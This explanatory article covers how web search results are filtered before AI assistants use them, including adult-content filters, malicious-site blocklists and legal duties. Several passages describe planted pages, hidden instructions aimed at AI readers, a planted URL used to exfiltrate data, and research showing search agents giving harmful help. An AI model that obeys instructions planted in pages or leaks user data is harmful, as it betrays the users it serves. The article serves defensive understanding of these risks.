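# How web search is filtered for AI assistants, and how bad pages still reach the model

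## How a web page reaches an AI assistant's answer

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce text. The learning stops at some date and is thin on obscure subjects, so the assistants can also search the web while they answer. Basing an answer on documents fetched at the time of the question is usually called grounding. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* gives its purpose as connecting a model's output to "verifiable sources of information". A reader can look up a verifiable source, but the source may still be unreliable.

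Strangers write the sources an assistant uses. It may base its answer on a government health page, or on one sentence that somebody added to a forum thread hoping a model would pick it up. Several filters, run by different companies for different purposes, sit between the open web and the model. What each one can catch depends on where it sits along that path.

### From a question to a ranked list

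OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells.

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and facts about people or companies that may have changed, and it answers from memory on established science or in creative writing. The researcher's question clearly calls for a search, but models don't always run one. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 logged answers from spring 2025, all from models with search available, and found no recorded page visit in 15.6% of them.

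Next, the model writes search queries, which are rarely the user's own words. In OpenAI's example, the question might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After seeing the results, the model may search again for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a drug the researcher never mentioned. The model can also use stored facts about the user, so a request for nearby restaurants might become a search for vegan ones.

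The number of search queries per question depends heavily on the model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website receives during an answer. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, averaged about one and a half queries per answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons for longer, averaged almost twelve over three rounds of searching, and more than half of its later queries used the operator that restricts a search to one site. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about American home internet to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, and repeated them over several weeks. Two runs on the same day shared 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. In 28% of its queries, the model added a brand that the user had not named. Nobody can therefore predict exactly which pages a question will bring in, and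 a filter that works well on search results for the user's own wording may face quite different results in practice.

The queries go to a search backend, the index and ranking service that returns web results to the model. Another company often runs this service. OpenAI may pass queries from business and university accounts to Microsoft's Bing. When Claude gained web search in March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Trust Center* (2025) that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of outside companies that handle customer data. He asked Claude for pelican facts and got the same ten results as on Brave. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic sub processors*, a later copy of the list, still includes Brave. AWS's *Web Search* explains that on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, OpenAI's GPT models search an index that Amazon builds and maintains, so the same model can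 get different search results depending on which company hosts it.

The backend ranks pages in a different order from the one a person sees on a public search engine. Chen and Koudas looked up the model's own queries on Google and found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. Even for Gemini, which uses Google Search, 93% of the cited pages were missing (Google has a separate, faster ranking for its models, called FastSearch). However, about half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30% of the domains (registered site names, such as example.com) cited in the AI summaries above Google's results were absent from the first page of results below. Searching Google for a question therefore gives a rough idea of which sites a model may have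 used, but it is a poor way to find out what the model read.

### Stored copies and live pages

A search index is a database of pages collected earlier by a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. A cache stores copies of pages. A live fetch is a new request to the site's own server when the user asks a question. The three can return different text for the same address.

OpenAI gives developers a setting, `external_web_access`, that controls whether its search tool can use the live web. It is on by default. When a developer turns it off, the tool uses only indexed and cached material. Amazon copied the setting and its default for Bedrock, but it currently provides no live access there, so a product moved from OpenAI's service can lose the live web even with the setting on. Searches on Bedrock use Amazon's index, and page requests use its cache. If a page is not in the cache, the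 model either reports this to the user or continues with the material it already has.

Other companies mix the methods. Google's tool for reading a given address tries its cache first and goes to the live site only if the page isn't there, according to PPC Land's *Google URL context tool now supports PDF analysis and scaled production use*. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the stored material may be stale. Anthropic's page-reading tool also keeps copies, and Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes how this can affect an answer. Claude kept reporting that Slack, a workplace chat program, had a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. It linked to the correct documentation page, but that page gave the limit as 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude had probably read an old copy of the page, not text that someone had planted.

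With a stored copy, the operator can inspect the text before any model reads it, and the site's owner cannot change it at the last moment. But corrections arrive late, and planted text can remain in the copy after it is removed from the original page. A live fetch brings the current version, which possibly no one has inspected. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional security setting that restricts browsing to cached content to stop private data from leaving through web requests. OpenAI warns there that a cached page may still contain malicious instructions that affect the answer.

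### Pages the model reads and pages it cites

A search result usually consists of a title, an address and a short extract of the page, called a snippet. The model can write its answer from snippets alone or retrieve more text. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. Recent versions of Claude can write a small program that filters the results and passes on only the parts that look relevant, so some retrieved text never reaches the model.

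The model then writes the answer and cites some of the pages. The retrieved sources, meaning everything the backend returned, far outnumber the cited ones.

| System | Pages retrieved per answer | Pages cited | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, in 2026 | 26 | 3 | Chen and Koudas |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Instant, in 2026 | 23 | 6 to 7 | Jiang and colleagues |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Thinking, in 2026 | 74 | 8 | Jiang and colleagues |
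| Perplexity's Sonar, in 2025 | 10 | 3 to 4 | Strauss and colleagues |

The counts are not strictly comparable. For instance, Jiang and colleagues count a page as cited if ChatGPT attached it to a displayed reference, even when the user never sees the page's address.

Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 citations by GPT-5.4 nano and found that all of them were to pages its search had returned. So a filter that keeps a page out of the search results also keeps it out of the citations. But a page can inform an answer without being cited. The model often consulted Reddit threads, for example, but their odds of being cited were less than a third of those for other pages of equal rank. Someone who checks an answer by clicking its links will rarely see these threads.

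Developers can ask OpenAI for the complete list of web addresses consulted, which is separate from the citations. Such lists may not always have been complete. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the citations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, pointed to pages missing from its search log, and they suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the log. Answers can also contain material that didn't come from the search. In the home-internet study, in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Some of those names may have come from uncited pages, but the model could also name many of the brands without searching, and filtering web results doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

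### Five points at which a page can drop out

AI systems may never read a published page, so Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, distinguish between publication, fetching, use by the model and any resulting action. Their main example is llms.txt, a file that some site owners publish to guide AI systems. In one sample of domains with the file, 97% recorded no requests for it in May 2026. The paper also reproduces results from an experiment in which attackers tried to push chosen texts through a search pipeline. One kind of attack got through retrieval in 91% of trials, remained after a second ranking step in 62.5%, and succeeded in the final answer in 48%, so nearly half the attempts that passed retrieval failed later.

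*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides the path from raw source to delivered answer into six stages. There are five practical places to stop a page from the open web.

Crawling and indexing come first. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of the site to leave alone. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and for training, and a site can refuse either one. If it refuses the search crawler, ChatGPT will not use the site in search answers, though it may still show a bare link. Commercial bot protection can also block a crawler, sometimes without the owner's knowledge, and OpenAI advises advertisers to check for this. An owner's choice to refuse crawlers doesn't indicate the site's quality, because a careful publisher may well opt out and a spammer has every reason to let them in. After crawling, the operator of the index chooses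 which pages to keep.

Whoever runs the search backend ranks the pages. The ranking acts as a filter, even if nobody designed it as one, because a page far down the list is unlikely to reach the answer. GPT-5.4 nano cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those between ranks 11 and 20. Part of this difference arises because the model favours what it reads first, as Chen and Koudas showed by shuffling the order. If an assistant's maker rents its search from another company, it can reorder or discard the results, but it cannot recover a page that the backend left out.

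Developers control a third filtering point, the domain lists that apply to a single query. A developer who builds a product on one of these models can tell the search tool to exclude certain domains or, with OpenAI or Anthropic, to use only domains the developer chooses. A hospital might allow only the sites of medical agencies and journals. There are limits on how many domains a list can include and how precisely it can specify them. Pages are filtered at this point only if the developer supplies a list.

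When the model requests a particular page, the operator of the fetching tool can refuse to fetch it. The best-documented checks guard the user's data. A web address can carry information, so a malicious page might induce the model to request an address containing the user's private details, which the attacker could then read in a server log. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* only opens addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes comparing the exact address with an independent index of public ones. OpenAI judged a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere.

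Site owners have less control at this stage than during crawling. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply when a user's request triggers the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company dropped its earlier commitment on 9 December 2025. A page that stayed out of the search index can therefore still reach the model if a user pastes its address.

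The last filter is the model's own reading of the pages. It can ignore a page, prefer another, or recognise that a passage was written to steer it. The assistant's maker shapes this reading through training and standing instructions, and it is the only stage that the model's maker always influences. On Bedrock, OpenAI influences almost nothing else, because Amazon runs the index and the cache and the customer builds the product. With Claude, Anthropic also controls the fetching tool. Google has more control than either OpenAI or Anthropic because it owns both the search engine and the model.

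### What the filters test for

The filters at these points test for at least six properties: whether the page is sexual or graphic, whether the site spreads malicious software or steals passwords, whether the domain has a good reputation among other sites, whether the claims are accurate, whether the publisher and the developer have permitted the page's use, and whether the page contains instructions addressed to the model.

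Each property needs a different kind of evidence. A page's words and pictures may be enough to tell whether it is adult. Evidence that a site is dangerous comes from its code or from victims' reports. Standing is judged mostly from links, and permission is judged from a written rule. Accuracy is harder to judge because someone has to compare the page's claims with the facts. Passing one test is often weak evidence that a page would pass the others. OpenAI says that passing its address check makes it less likely that the address carries private data, but does not guarantee that the content is trustworthy.

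The properties are somewhat related. Reputable sites are presumably right more often than obscure ones, and a filter can use that. But people who plant text can look for places that have some of the properties but not others, such as a respected site that lets anyone post. It also matters whether a filter evaluates a whole domain, a page, or a single passage at a time.

Six invented pages, lettered A to F, serve as test cases from here on.

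- **Page A** is a clinic's page on contraception. It is accurate and harmless, and it uses many of the words and drawings that also occur on sexual sites.
- **Page B** is a fake shop, one week old, with the logo and photographs of a real brand. It takes payment and sends nothing. The text is ordinary sales copy.
- **Page C** is a long Reddit thread in which dozens of people compare products in good faith. A stranger has added one comment that promotes a product, worded like all the rest.
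- **Page D** belongs to a little-known specialist who has spent years on a narrow subject. Everything on it is correct, and hardly any other site links to it.
- **Page E** is an article on a polished news site that publishes false stories. The site is technically sound, carries no malicious code and welcomes every crawler.
- **Page F** is a good article on a reputable site. Its code also contains text that human visitors cannot see, with instructions for any AI model that reads the page.

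## Filters for adult and harmful content

An adult-content filter removes sexual or graphic results from a search. Google and Bing call theirs SafeSearch, and parents and schools have long used it to keep pornography away from children. The filter checks only whether a page is explicit, so it can easily let through a fake shop (Page B) or a false news story (Page E), and it may block a clinic's page on contraception (Page A).

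### What the filter classifies

According to Google's guide for site owners, *SafeSearch and your website*, SafeSearch filters results that lead to pictures or videos of sex, nudity, violence or gore, as well as escort services and pages that link to explicit material. Software identifies these results using machine learning and signals that include the words on the page and in links. One of the strongest signals is a label that publishers can add to a page's code to mark it as adult. Google filters every page with that label, including harmless pages that a publisher has labeled carelessly.

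Words are unreliable evidence that a page is adult content, because many also have an innocent meaning. In 2010 the Canadian history magazine *The Beaver* changed its name to avoid being confused with pornography.

The filter can remove one image, one page or a whole site. According to Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*, if a site mixes many explicit pages with ordinary ones, the filter may remove all of them unless the owner moves the explicit ones to a separate domain or subdomain. An age gate that blocks Google's crawler can also get a whole site filtered. Explicit comments from strangers can do the same to an otherwise harmless site if the owner doesn't moderate them. An owner can check by searching for a page with SafeSearch off and then on. If the page disappears, the filter has probably removed it for that query.

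### Settings and network locks

Google offers three settings for explicit search results. "Filter" removes them and is the default for users Google's systems flag as possibly under 18. "Blur", the default for other users, obscures explicit images but still shows explicit text and links if they are relevant. "Off" shows everything. Blur would filter almost nothing for a language model that reads only a page's text.

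Brave's public search engine has a similar gap in its middle setting. Brave's *Safe Search* explains that "Moderate" keeps adult images out of the main results, but links to adult sites may still appear.

A school can lock SafeSearch for its whole network, as described in Google's *Lock SafeSearch for accounts, devices & networks you manage*. The administrator changes the network's DNS records, which translate site names into numerical addresses, so that requests for Google go to a special address. Google applies SafeSearch to every search that arrives there, and users can't turn it off in their browsers. Governments can use the same method. In July 2022, Iranians found that their mobile networks had locked SafeSearch for everyone, including adults.

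The lock works only when the student's own computer contacts Google. If the student asks an AI assistant instead, the assistant company's servers normally send the search, without using the school's directory. The school can block the assistant or rely on whatever filter the company has chosen.

### Defaults in search services for AI

Developers who buy search results for an AI product usually choose the filter setting themselves. Brave's ordinary web search, which its *Service APIs* describes as "intended for human consumption", filters explicit content by default. For news, Brave also filters suggestive content. But Brave directs developers of chatbots and agents to a separate service that returns extracts of pages, and its *AI Search* states that this service applies no filter by default, except to local results. Tavily, which sells search to developers of AI agents, offers a filter for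 adult and unsafe content on all its plans, but the filter is off by default and unavailable at the two fastest search settings. Exa's *Search API Reference* describes a similar filter, also off by default.

| Service | Settings | If the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Brave, web search | off, moderate, strict | moderate |
| Brave, news search | off, moderate, strict | strict |
| Brave, search for AI | off, moderate, strict | off, except for local results |
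| Tavily | on, off | off |
| Exa | on, off | off |

Leaving the filter off can make sense for customers who, as Google Cloud notes, need a wide range of information, even if it includes explicit content. Google Cloud's Agent Search, which other companies use to build search into their applications, has a SafeSearch switch for website results. It also screens the written summary for sexual, violent and toxic material, even when SafeSearch is off. If this check blocks a summary, the developer receives a code indicating a potential policy violation.

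Microsoft lists parameters such as location, language and freshness for its two tools that ground answers in Bing results, but no adult-content setting. An older Bing search service for developers had one. In *Safe search set to 'strict'*, a question on Microsoft's forum, Ionut V observed that bing.com shows a message when strict filtering hides results. A reply explained that the developer service simply leaves the blocked results out.

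People who use an assistant are therefore unlikely to know which filter applied to their question. Knowing that Claude has used Brave isn't enough to identify the filter, because each of Brave's three services has a different default, which customers can override.

### How many harmless pages a filter removes

Every filter misses some explicit pages and removes some harmless ones. Google's *Fix problems with SafeSearch* says that "no filter is 100% accurate", and Google lists sex education sites among the sites SafeSearch may wrongly hide.

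Page A shows why it is hard to decide what counts as explicit. Under Google's rules, the clinic's text should be acceptable, but its drawings might not be. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Has No Objective Metric For Adultness* (2021) quotes Google's content policy as permitting medical and scientific terms related to anatomy or sex education. But Google's guide for site owners counted nudity as explicit even if it illustrated a medical procedure.

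The most useful measurements are more than twenty years old. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002) tested seven products then used by schools, libraries and families. At their least restrictive settings, the products blocked 87% of pornographic sites and only 1.4% of health sites, but they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for some terms related to sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay". At the most restrictive settings, they blocked 91% of pornographic sites and 24% of health sites, about seventeen times as many health sites as at the least restrictive settings.

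A year later, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard's Berkman Center found that SafeSearch itself excluded many innocuous websites, including some from the White House, IBM and the American Library Association. Both studies are old, and modern classifiers are probably much better, particularly with images, but the old rates still illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose an assistant's health searches bring in 10,000 pages, of which 1% are adult. That makes 100 adult pages and 9,900 harmless ones. With the 2002 rates, the filter would do the following:

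| Setting | Adult pages caught | Harmless pages lost | Harmless pages lost per adult page caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive (catches 87%, wrongly removes 1.4%) | 87 | 139 | 1.6 |
| Moderate (catches 90%, wrongly removes 5%) | 90 | 495 | 5.5 |
| Most restrictive (catches 91%, wrongly removes 24%) | 91 | 2,376 | 26 |

Even with a false positive rate of 1.4%, the filter removes more harmless pages than adult ones, because there are 99 harmless pages for every adult page. If 30% of the pages were adult, the same setting would remove 2,610 adult pages and only 98 harmless ones. A filter's value depends heavily on what people search for. Leaving the filter off seems reasonable for a medical research tool, whose searches rarely bring up pornography. It seems much less reasonable for a children's homework helper, where one explicit page may matter more than several missing harmless ones.

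### Text that helps someone do harm

Some text is dangerous because of what a reader could do with it. A court judgment may describe in detail how a stalker followed a victim. The judgment is a public record with no explicit content, and a lawyer may have good reason to read it, but an answer that combines details from several such cases could help another stalker. A page filter can't easily prevent this because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

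In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching makes a model more likely to give harmful help. (The paper is unrelated to Google's filter or to Dong and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) They gave four small open models 1,732 harmful requests from three public collections. Each model answered first from memory, then with documents that the system always fetched using the user's own words, and then as a search agent that chose whether to search and what to search for. They also trained two of the agents to answer factual questions more accurately. All the documents came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged the answers.

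The table gives the share of harmful answers on one of the collections, StrongREJECT, which contains 313 plainly worded requests.

| Model | From memory | Documents always added | Search agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | – |
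| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | – |

Adding documents raised the harmful rate for every model. Three of the four also did worse as agents than from memory, and training for accuracy increased the rate further. The largest model did no worse as an agent, so the effect may be weaker in the far larger models behind today's assistants. A second collection, WildTeaming, contains disguised requests, for example ones framed as role play. The models already gave harmful answers to between 56% and 87% of these from memory, and search made little difference.

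Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent may begin with a harmless aim, such as finding real cases to explain the legal consequences of kidnapping. They suggest that once it finds the details, it tends to stay consistent with them and repeat too much. They found a correlation of 0.75 between harmful answers and searching, especially with unsafe queries. Part of that correlation may arise because more blatant requests could well produce both more unsafe queries and more harmful answers.

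Filtering helped very little. Removing unsafe documents from the search results of the accuracy-trained 7-billion-parameter agent lowered its harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking unsafe queries brought it to 31.1%. The agent still gave harmful answers when it had only safe documents, so at least some of the problem lies in how the model behaves as an agent. A document filter might help more on the open web, which probably has more unsafe content to remove than Wikipedia does.

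Their remedy is to train the agent on 79,168 factual questions mixed with 12,204 harmful requests. On the factual questions, it earns a reward for a correct answer. On a harmful request, leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward is

0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

Here F is the score for the final answer. It is −1.5 if the answer is harmful, and otherwise between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful the answer is. The terms v₁, v₂ and v₃ score up to three search queries, with +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one. Refusing scores higher than giving harmful help, but the agent scores highest when it offers something safe and useful, such as advice on recognising a phishing email when someone asks how to write one.

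After this training, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful answers to 3.3% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 36.3% for the agent trained only for accuracy. On the disguised requests, the rates were 15.6% and 87.3%, respectively. The smaller model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

Factual accuracy fell only slightly. The larger agent scored 54.9% on the TriviaQA test with either kind of training, while the smaller one lost 1.3 percentage points on HotpotQA, which requires combining several documents. The larger agent searched much less often in response to harmful requests, doing so in 4.9% of StrongREJECT cases, down from 68.6%. Its safe answers there became more helpful on average, rising from 2.24 to 2.62 out of 4, but its safe answers to the disguised requests became less helpful. A version trained without the rewards for helpfulness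 and safe queries had an even lower harmful rate on StrongREJECT, 2.7%, but its safe answers scored only 1.83 for helpfulness.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so the agent may have learned that judge's preferences in particular. The accuracy tests use general-knowledge questions, so they probably wouldn't show whether the agent had become too cautious about legitimate questions on contraception or computer security.

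### Legal duties and the right to object

The law gives companies another reason to filter. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let people search more than one website or database. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, told companies in an open letter in November 2024 that this includes generative AI tools built into existing search engines and standalone tools that provide live web results. An assistant with web search can therefore have the legal duties of a search service.

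Such a service has to take proportionate steps against illegal content. If children are likely to use it, it also has to minimise the risk that they encounter pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the children's duties in July 2025. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An adult-content filter covers only part of these duties, because a page that encourages an eating disorder may contain no nudity or gore. A developer who builds a children's assistant on one of the search services above may also have to switch the filter on.

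The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. Both must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. They must do the same for risks to freedom of expression and information, so excessive filtering also counts as a problem.

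How this applies to AI search depends partly on how a company packages it. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) compare Copilot inside Bing, Gemini among Google's services, and ChatGPT as a standalone product, and find that European law treats them differently although people use them for much the same purpose. The EU's AI Act also applies, but it is a product-safety law that concentrates on what happens before release, while the Digital Services Act concentrates on services in operation. Çetin and colleagues distinguish moderating a model's behaviour, mainly through training, from moderating content with classifiers and blockers. They want both kinds of oversight for AI search, however a company deploys it. Zhan and colleagues' results support that combination, since filters alone barely changed what their agents did.

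A common objection to these filters is that they are opaque and hard to challenge. Google's John Mueller said in 2021 that there is "no objective metric for 'adultness'", as Search Engine Roundtable reported, so site owners have only rough categories to guide them. An owner who has fixed a problem should wait two or three months before asking Google for a review, because its classifiers may take that long to process the site again. During that time, a clinic's page could fail to reach the readers who most need it.

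Legal protection for such owners is uneven. The UK Act requires search services to accept complaints from British website owners whose pages they have removed or demoted to comply with the Act's safety duties. The EU Act's fullest rights to an explanation and an appeal apply to decisions by hosting services and online platforms, and search engines don't clearly belong to either group. Owners also have to notice the loss before they can complain. On Google they can compare results with SafeSearch on and off, but they can't change the setting a developer has chosen inside an AI assistant.

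## Blocklists of malicious sites

A malicious site harms the people who visit it. Phishing sites imitate a bank or an employer to collect passwords, and malware sites install software that damages a computer or spies on its owner. Fraudulent sites include the fake shop (Page B), which takes payment and sends nothing. The false news site (Page E) is not malicious in this sense, because it may mislead its readers but doesn't take their passwords or money. A filter for malicious sites should let it through, along with pages that are merely badly written.

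The usual defence is a blocklist, which is a list of sites to shut out. Browser makers can strengthen a browser against code that attacks the computer. But phishing and fraud depend on people trusting the wrong site, so the browser has to warn them before they act, as Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* explains. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use Google's blocklist, Safe Browsing. Google's *Overview* says it covers phishing and other deceptive sites, and sites that host malware or unwanted software. Safe Browsing is free for non-commercial use only. Businesses can use Web Risk, and Google Cloud's *Web Risk Lists* describes its coverage in nearly the same terms.

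Safe Browsing's warnings appear in a person's browser, so they don't apply when an assistant's servers fetch a page. The browser has nothing to check until the person clicks a link. If the assistant copies something harmful into its answer, such as a fake support number, the person may never see a warning. An AI company that wants this protection has to check web addresses itself.

### How Safe Browsing checks an address

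Safe Browsing deals with two problems in comparing web addresses with a list. The same page's address can be written in many ways, and sending every address to Google would reveal a person's whole browsing history.

The browser first reduces the address to a standard form, following the rules in Google's *URLs and Hashing*. Otherwise, a scammer could avoid the list by respelling an address. For example, the browser reduces the invented address `Shop.Example.com/old/../sale/shoes.html?colour=red#top` to `shop.example.com/sale/shoes.html?colour=red`. It puts the host name in lower case, drops `#top`, which only marks a place on the page, and removes `old/../`, which means entering a folder and leaving it again.

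Google may have listed one page, a folder or a whole site, so the browser also builds broader versions of the address. This example gives eight:

| Part covered | On the subdomain | On the main domain |
|---|---|---|
| Page with its parameter | `shop.example.com/sale/shoes.html?colour=red` | `example.com/sale/shoes.html?colour=red` |
| Page | `shop.example.com/sale/shoes.html` | `example.com/sale/shoes.html` |
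| Folder | `shop.example.com/sale/` | `example.com/sale/` |
| Everything | `shop.example.com/` | `example.com/` |

If any of the eight versions is on the list, the browser blocks the page. A longer address can produce up to 30 versions, by combining five host names with six paths. Google can therefore block one bad folder without blocking the rest of the site, but it can't block a single passage, such as the planted comment in a Reddit thread (Page C).

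Next, the browser applies SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The browser takes the first 32 bits of each hash, called the prefix, and looks for it in a downloaded list of prefixes that belong to bad addresses. Usually there is no match, and the check ends without Google learning anything.

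If a prefix does match, the browser asks Google for confirmation. Under the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode*, it sends only the prefix, and Google returns every full hash on its list that begins with that prefix. The browser blocks the page only if one of these matches a full hash it computed from the page's address. If the request fails, the browser treats the page as safe, so a network fault can let a bad page through.

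The confirmation step lets Google correct mistakes quickly. If Google removes a site from the list, browsers with an old copy will still find a matching prefix, but Google will no longer confirm the match. New entries take longer to take effect. Educated Guesswork explains that a browser doesn't contact Google if its downloaded list lacks the site's prefix, so it can't detect a new scam site until the next download.

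Google receives only a prefix that many web addresses share, but several matching prefixes from one site can make it fairly easy to guess which site a person visited. Google therefore offers an optional relay, run by another company, that hides the user's IP address. It also offers a simpler service in which Google receives the full web address.

### How often a harmless address matches by chance

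There are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible prefixes. In 2022, Educated Guesswork put the list at about 3 million entries. Hashes behave like random numbers, so the chance that one harmless text matches some prefix on the list is

p = 3,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,430.

The example address has eight versions, and each could match. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ ≈ 0.0056, or about 1 in 180.

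For an address with all 30 versions, it is about 1 in 48. A list twice as long would roughly double these rates.

An assistant reads many pages per answer, so chance matches would add up. Chen and Koudas found that GPT-5.4 nano retrieved 26 pages per answer. If each page came from a different site and had eight versions, the chance that a filter relying on prefixes alone would remove at least one harmless page from an answer would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁶, or about 13.5%. With the 74 pages that GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved, it would be about one in three.

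Comparing full hashes reduces the chance of an accidental match to 3 million in 2²⁵⁶, which is effectively zero. If Safe Browsing blocks a harmless page, Google has misjudged the page or something else on its site.

The confirmation also protects against deliberate collisions. An attacker could find an address whose hash prefix matches that of a competitor's site, put malware there, and wait for Google to list it. A browser that relied on prefixes alone would then block the competitor's site too. Educated Guesswork suggests that browsers could instead store longer hashes, perhaps 128 bits, and skip the confirmation. That would improve privacy, but each update would require up to four times as much data.

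### Choosing how much evidence is enough

A blocklist either includes a site or doesn't, though the evidence against the site may be strong or weak. Some services let the developer decide how much evidence to require. Enterprise Web Search, a Google Cloud grounding tool for businesses, has an optional setting called `blocking_confidence`. The developer picks a confidence level from a scale named `PhishBlockThreshold`, and the tool removes sites at or above that level from the search results, so a lower level blocks more sites.

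Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 search results include ten phishing pages. A high threshold, which blocks only pages with strong evidence against them, would remove five of the phishing pages and one harmless page. Lowering the threshold to block pages with weak evidence as well would remove nine phishing pages and 40 harmless ones.

As with adult-content filters, the better setting depends on who uses the tool. The choice matters most for new sites, because there has been little time to collect evidence against them and a high threshold will tend to let them through.

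### Why lists lag behind

A blocklist can block a malicious site only after someone has found the site, checked it and added it to the list, and the updated list has reached users. Scammers can delay the first two steps with cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to security scanners and the scam to everyone else.

Many malicious sites disappear before a stored blocklist can include them. SecurityWeek's *Chrome’s Standard Safe Browsing Now Has Real-Time URL Protection* reported Google's estimate that bad sites exist for less than ten minutes on average. In March 2024, Google added live checks to Chrome's standard protection, which had previously refreshed its stored list every 30 to 60 minutes.

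The current version of Safe Browsing can use a second stored list, of sites that are probably harmless. Under the procedure in Google's *Real Time Mode*, an address that matches this list gets only the older check against downloaded prefixes. For other addresses, the browser queries Google's servers immediately, unless it has a recent answer stored. A week-old shop is unlikely to be on the harmless list, so it would get the live check. A scam page on a well-known hosting service might get only the older check if the list includes the whole service.

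Live checks remove the wait for a download, but Google still has to discover the site. *PhishLumos* (2025) gives some idea of how long human checking takes. Its AI agents start from one suspicious address and look for the rest of the same phishing campaign. They identified campaigns a median of 192.8 hours (about eight days) before a human analyst confirmed the site as malicious. Automated blocklists may act sooner than the analyst. The agents also found 77,391 addresses missing from the original data. They produced no false positives in a check against top-ranking websites, but a new, legitimate shop wouldn't be among those.

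For registered domains, the delays can be much longer. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had a median detection time of 42.4 days and an average of 277.3. The average is probably high because some domains sit unused or have a legitimate use for a long time before anyone uses them for phishing. Phishing.Database listed the same domains a median of 64.4 days after the Working Group did, and Phishunt.io a median of 930.8 days after. But the comparison starts with domains that the Working Group had already detected, so it is weak evidence about how often another list detects a domain first.

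These figures seem hard to reconcile with Google's ten minutes because they measure different things. One domain can host many short-lived pages. Studies based on blocklists also include only sites that eventually appeared on a list, so a site that vanished after ten minutes may be missing from the data.

AI search can add a further delay. A search backend may collect a page before anyone has added it to a blocklist, then keep serving the stored copy. If the operator checks the blocklist only when it collects pages, it will miss that page. Checking again when the user asks a question would use the latest list.

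### How often AI search cites malicious sites

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested what gets past the filters in seven products: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, Grok, Kimi, Doubao and TextCortex. The researchers collected malicious addresses from three threat databases, used a model to extract five keywords from each site, and randomly chose 100 of the resulting keyword lists.

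The researchers entered each keyword list unchanged and also rephrased it as a natural question. The list for the MetaMask wallet, for example, included "crypto wallet" and "recovery mode", and the question asked how to use the wallet with those features. They also submitted 457 web addresses taken from the products' responses, as a user might when asking for a page summary.

Luo and colleagues call a malicious address a "main risk" if the answer cites it without a warning. They call it a "warning risk" if the answer cites it but warns the user or suggests a legitimate site. They call it a "source risk" if it appears only in the list of sources, because the user has to look for it there.

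With the keyword lists, more than 39% of responses contained some risk for every product except Copilot, which displayed no separate source list at the time. Grok cited a malicious site without warning in 41 of 100 responses, TextCortex in 34 and Kimi in 32.

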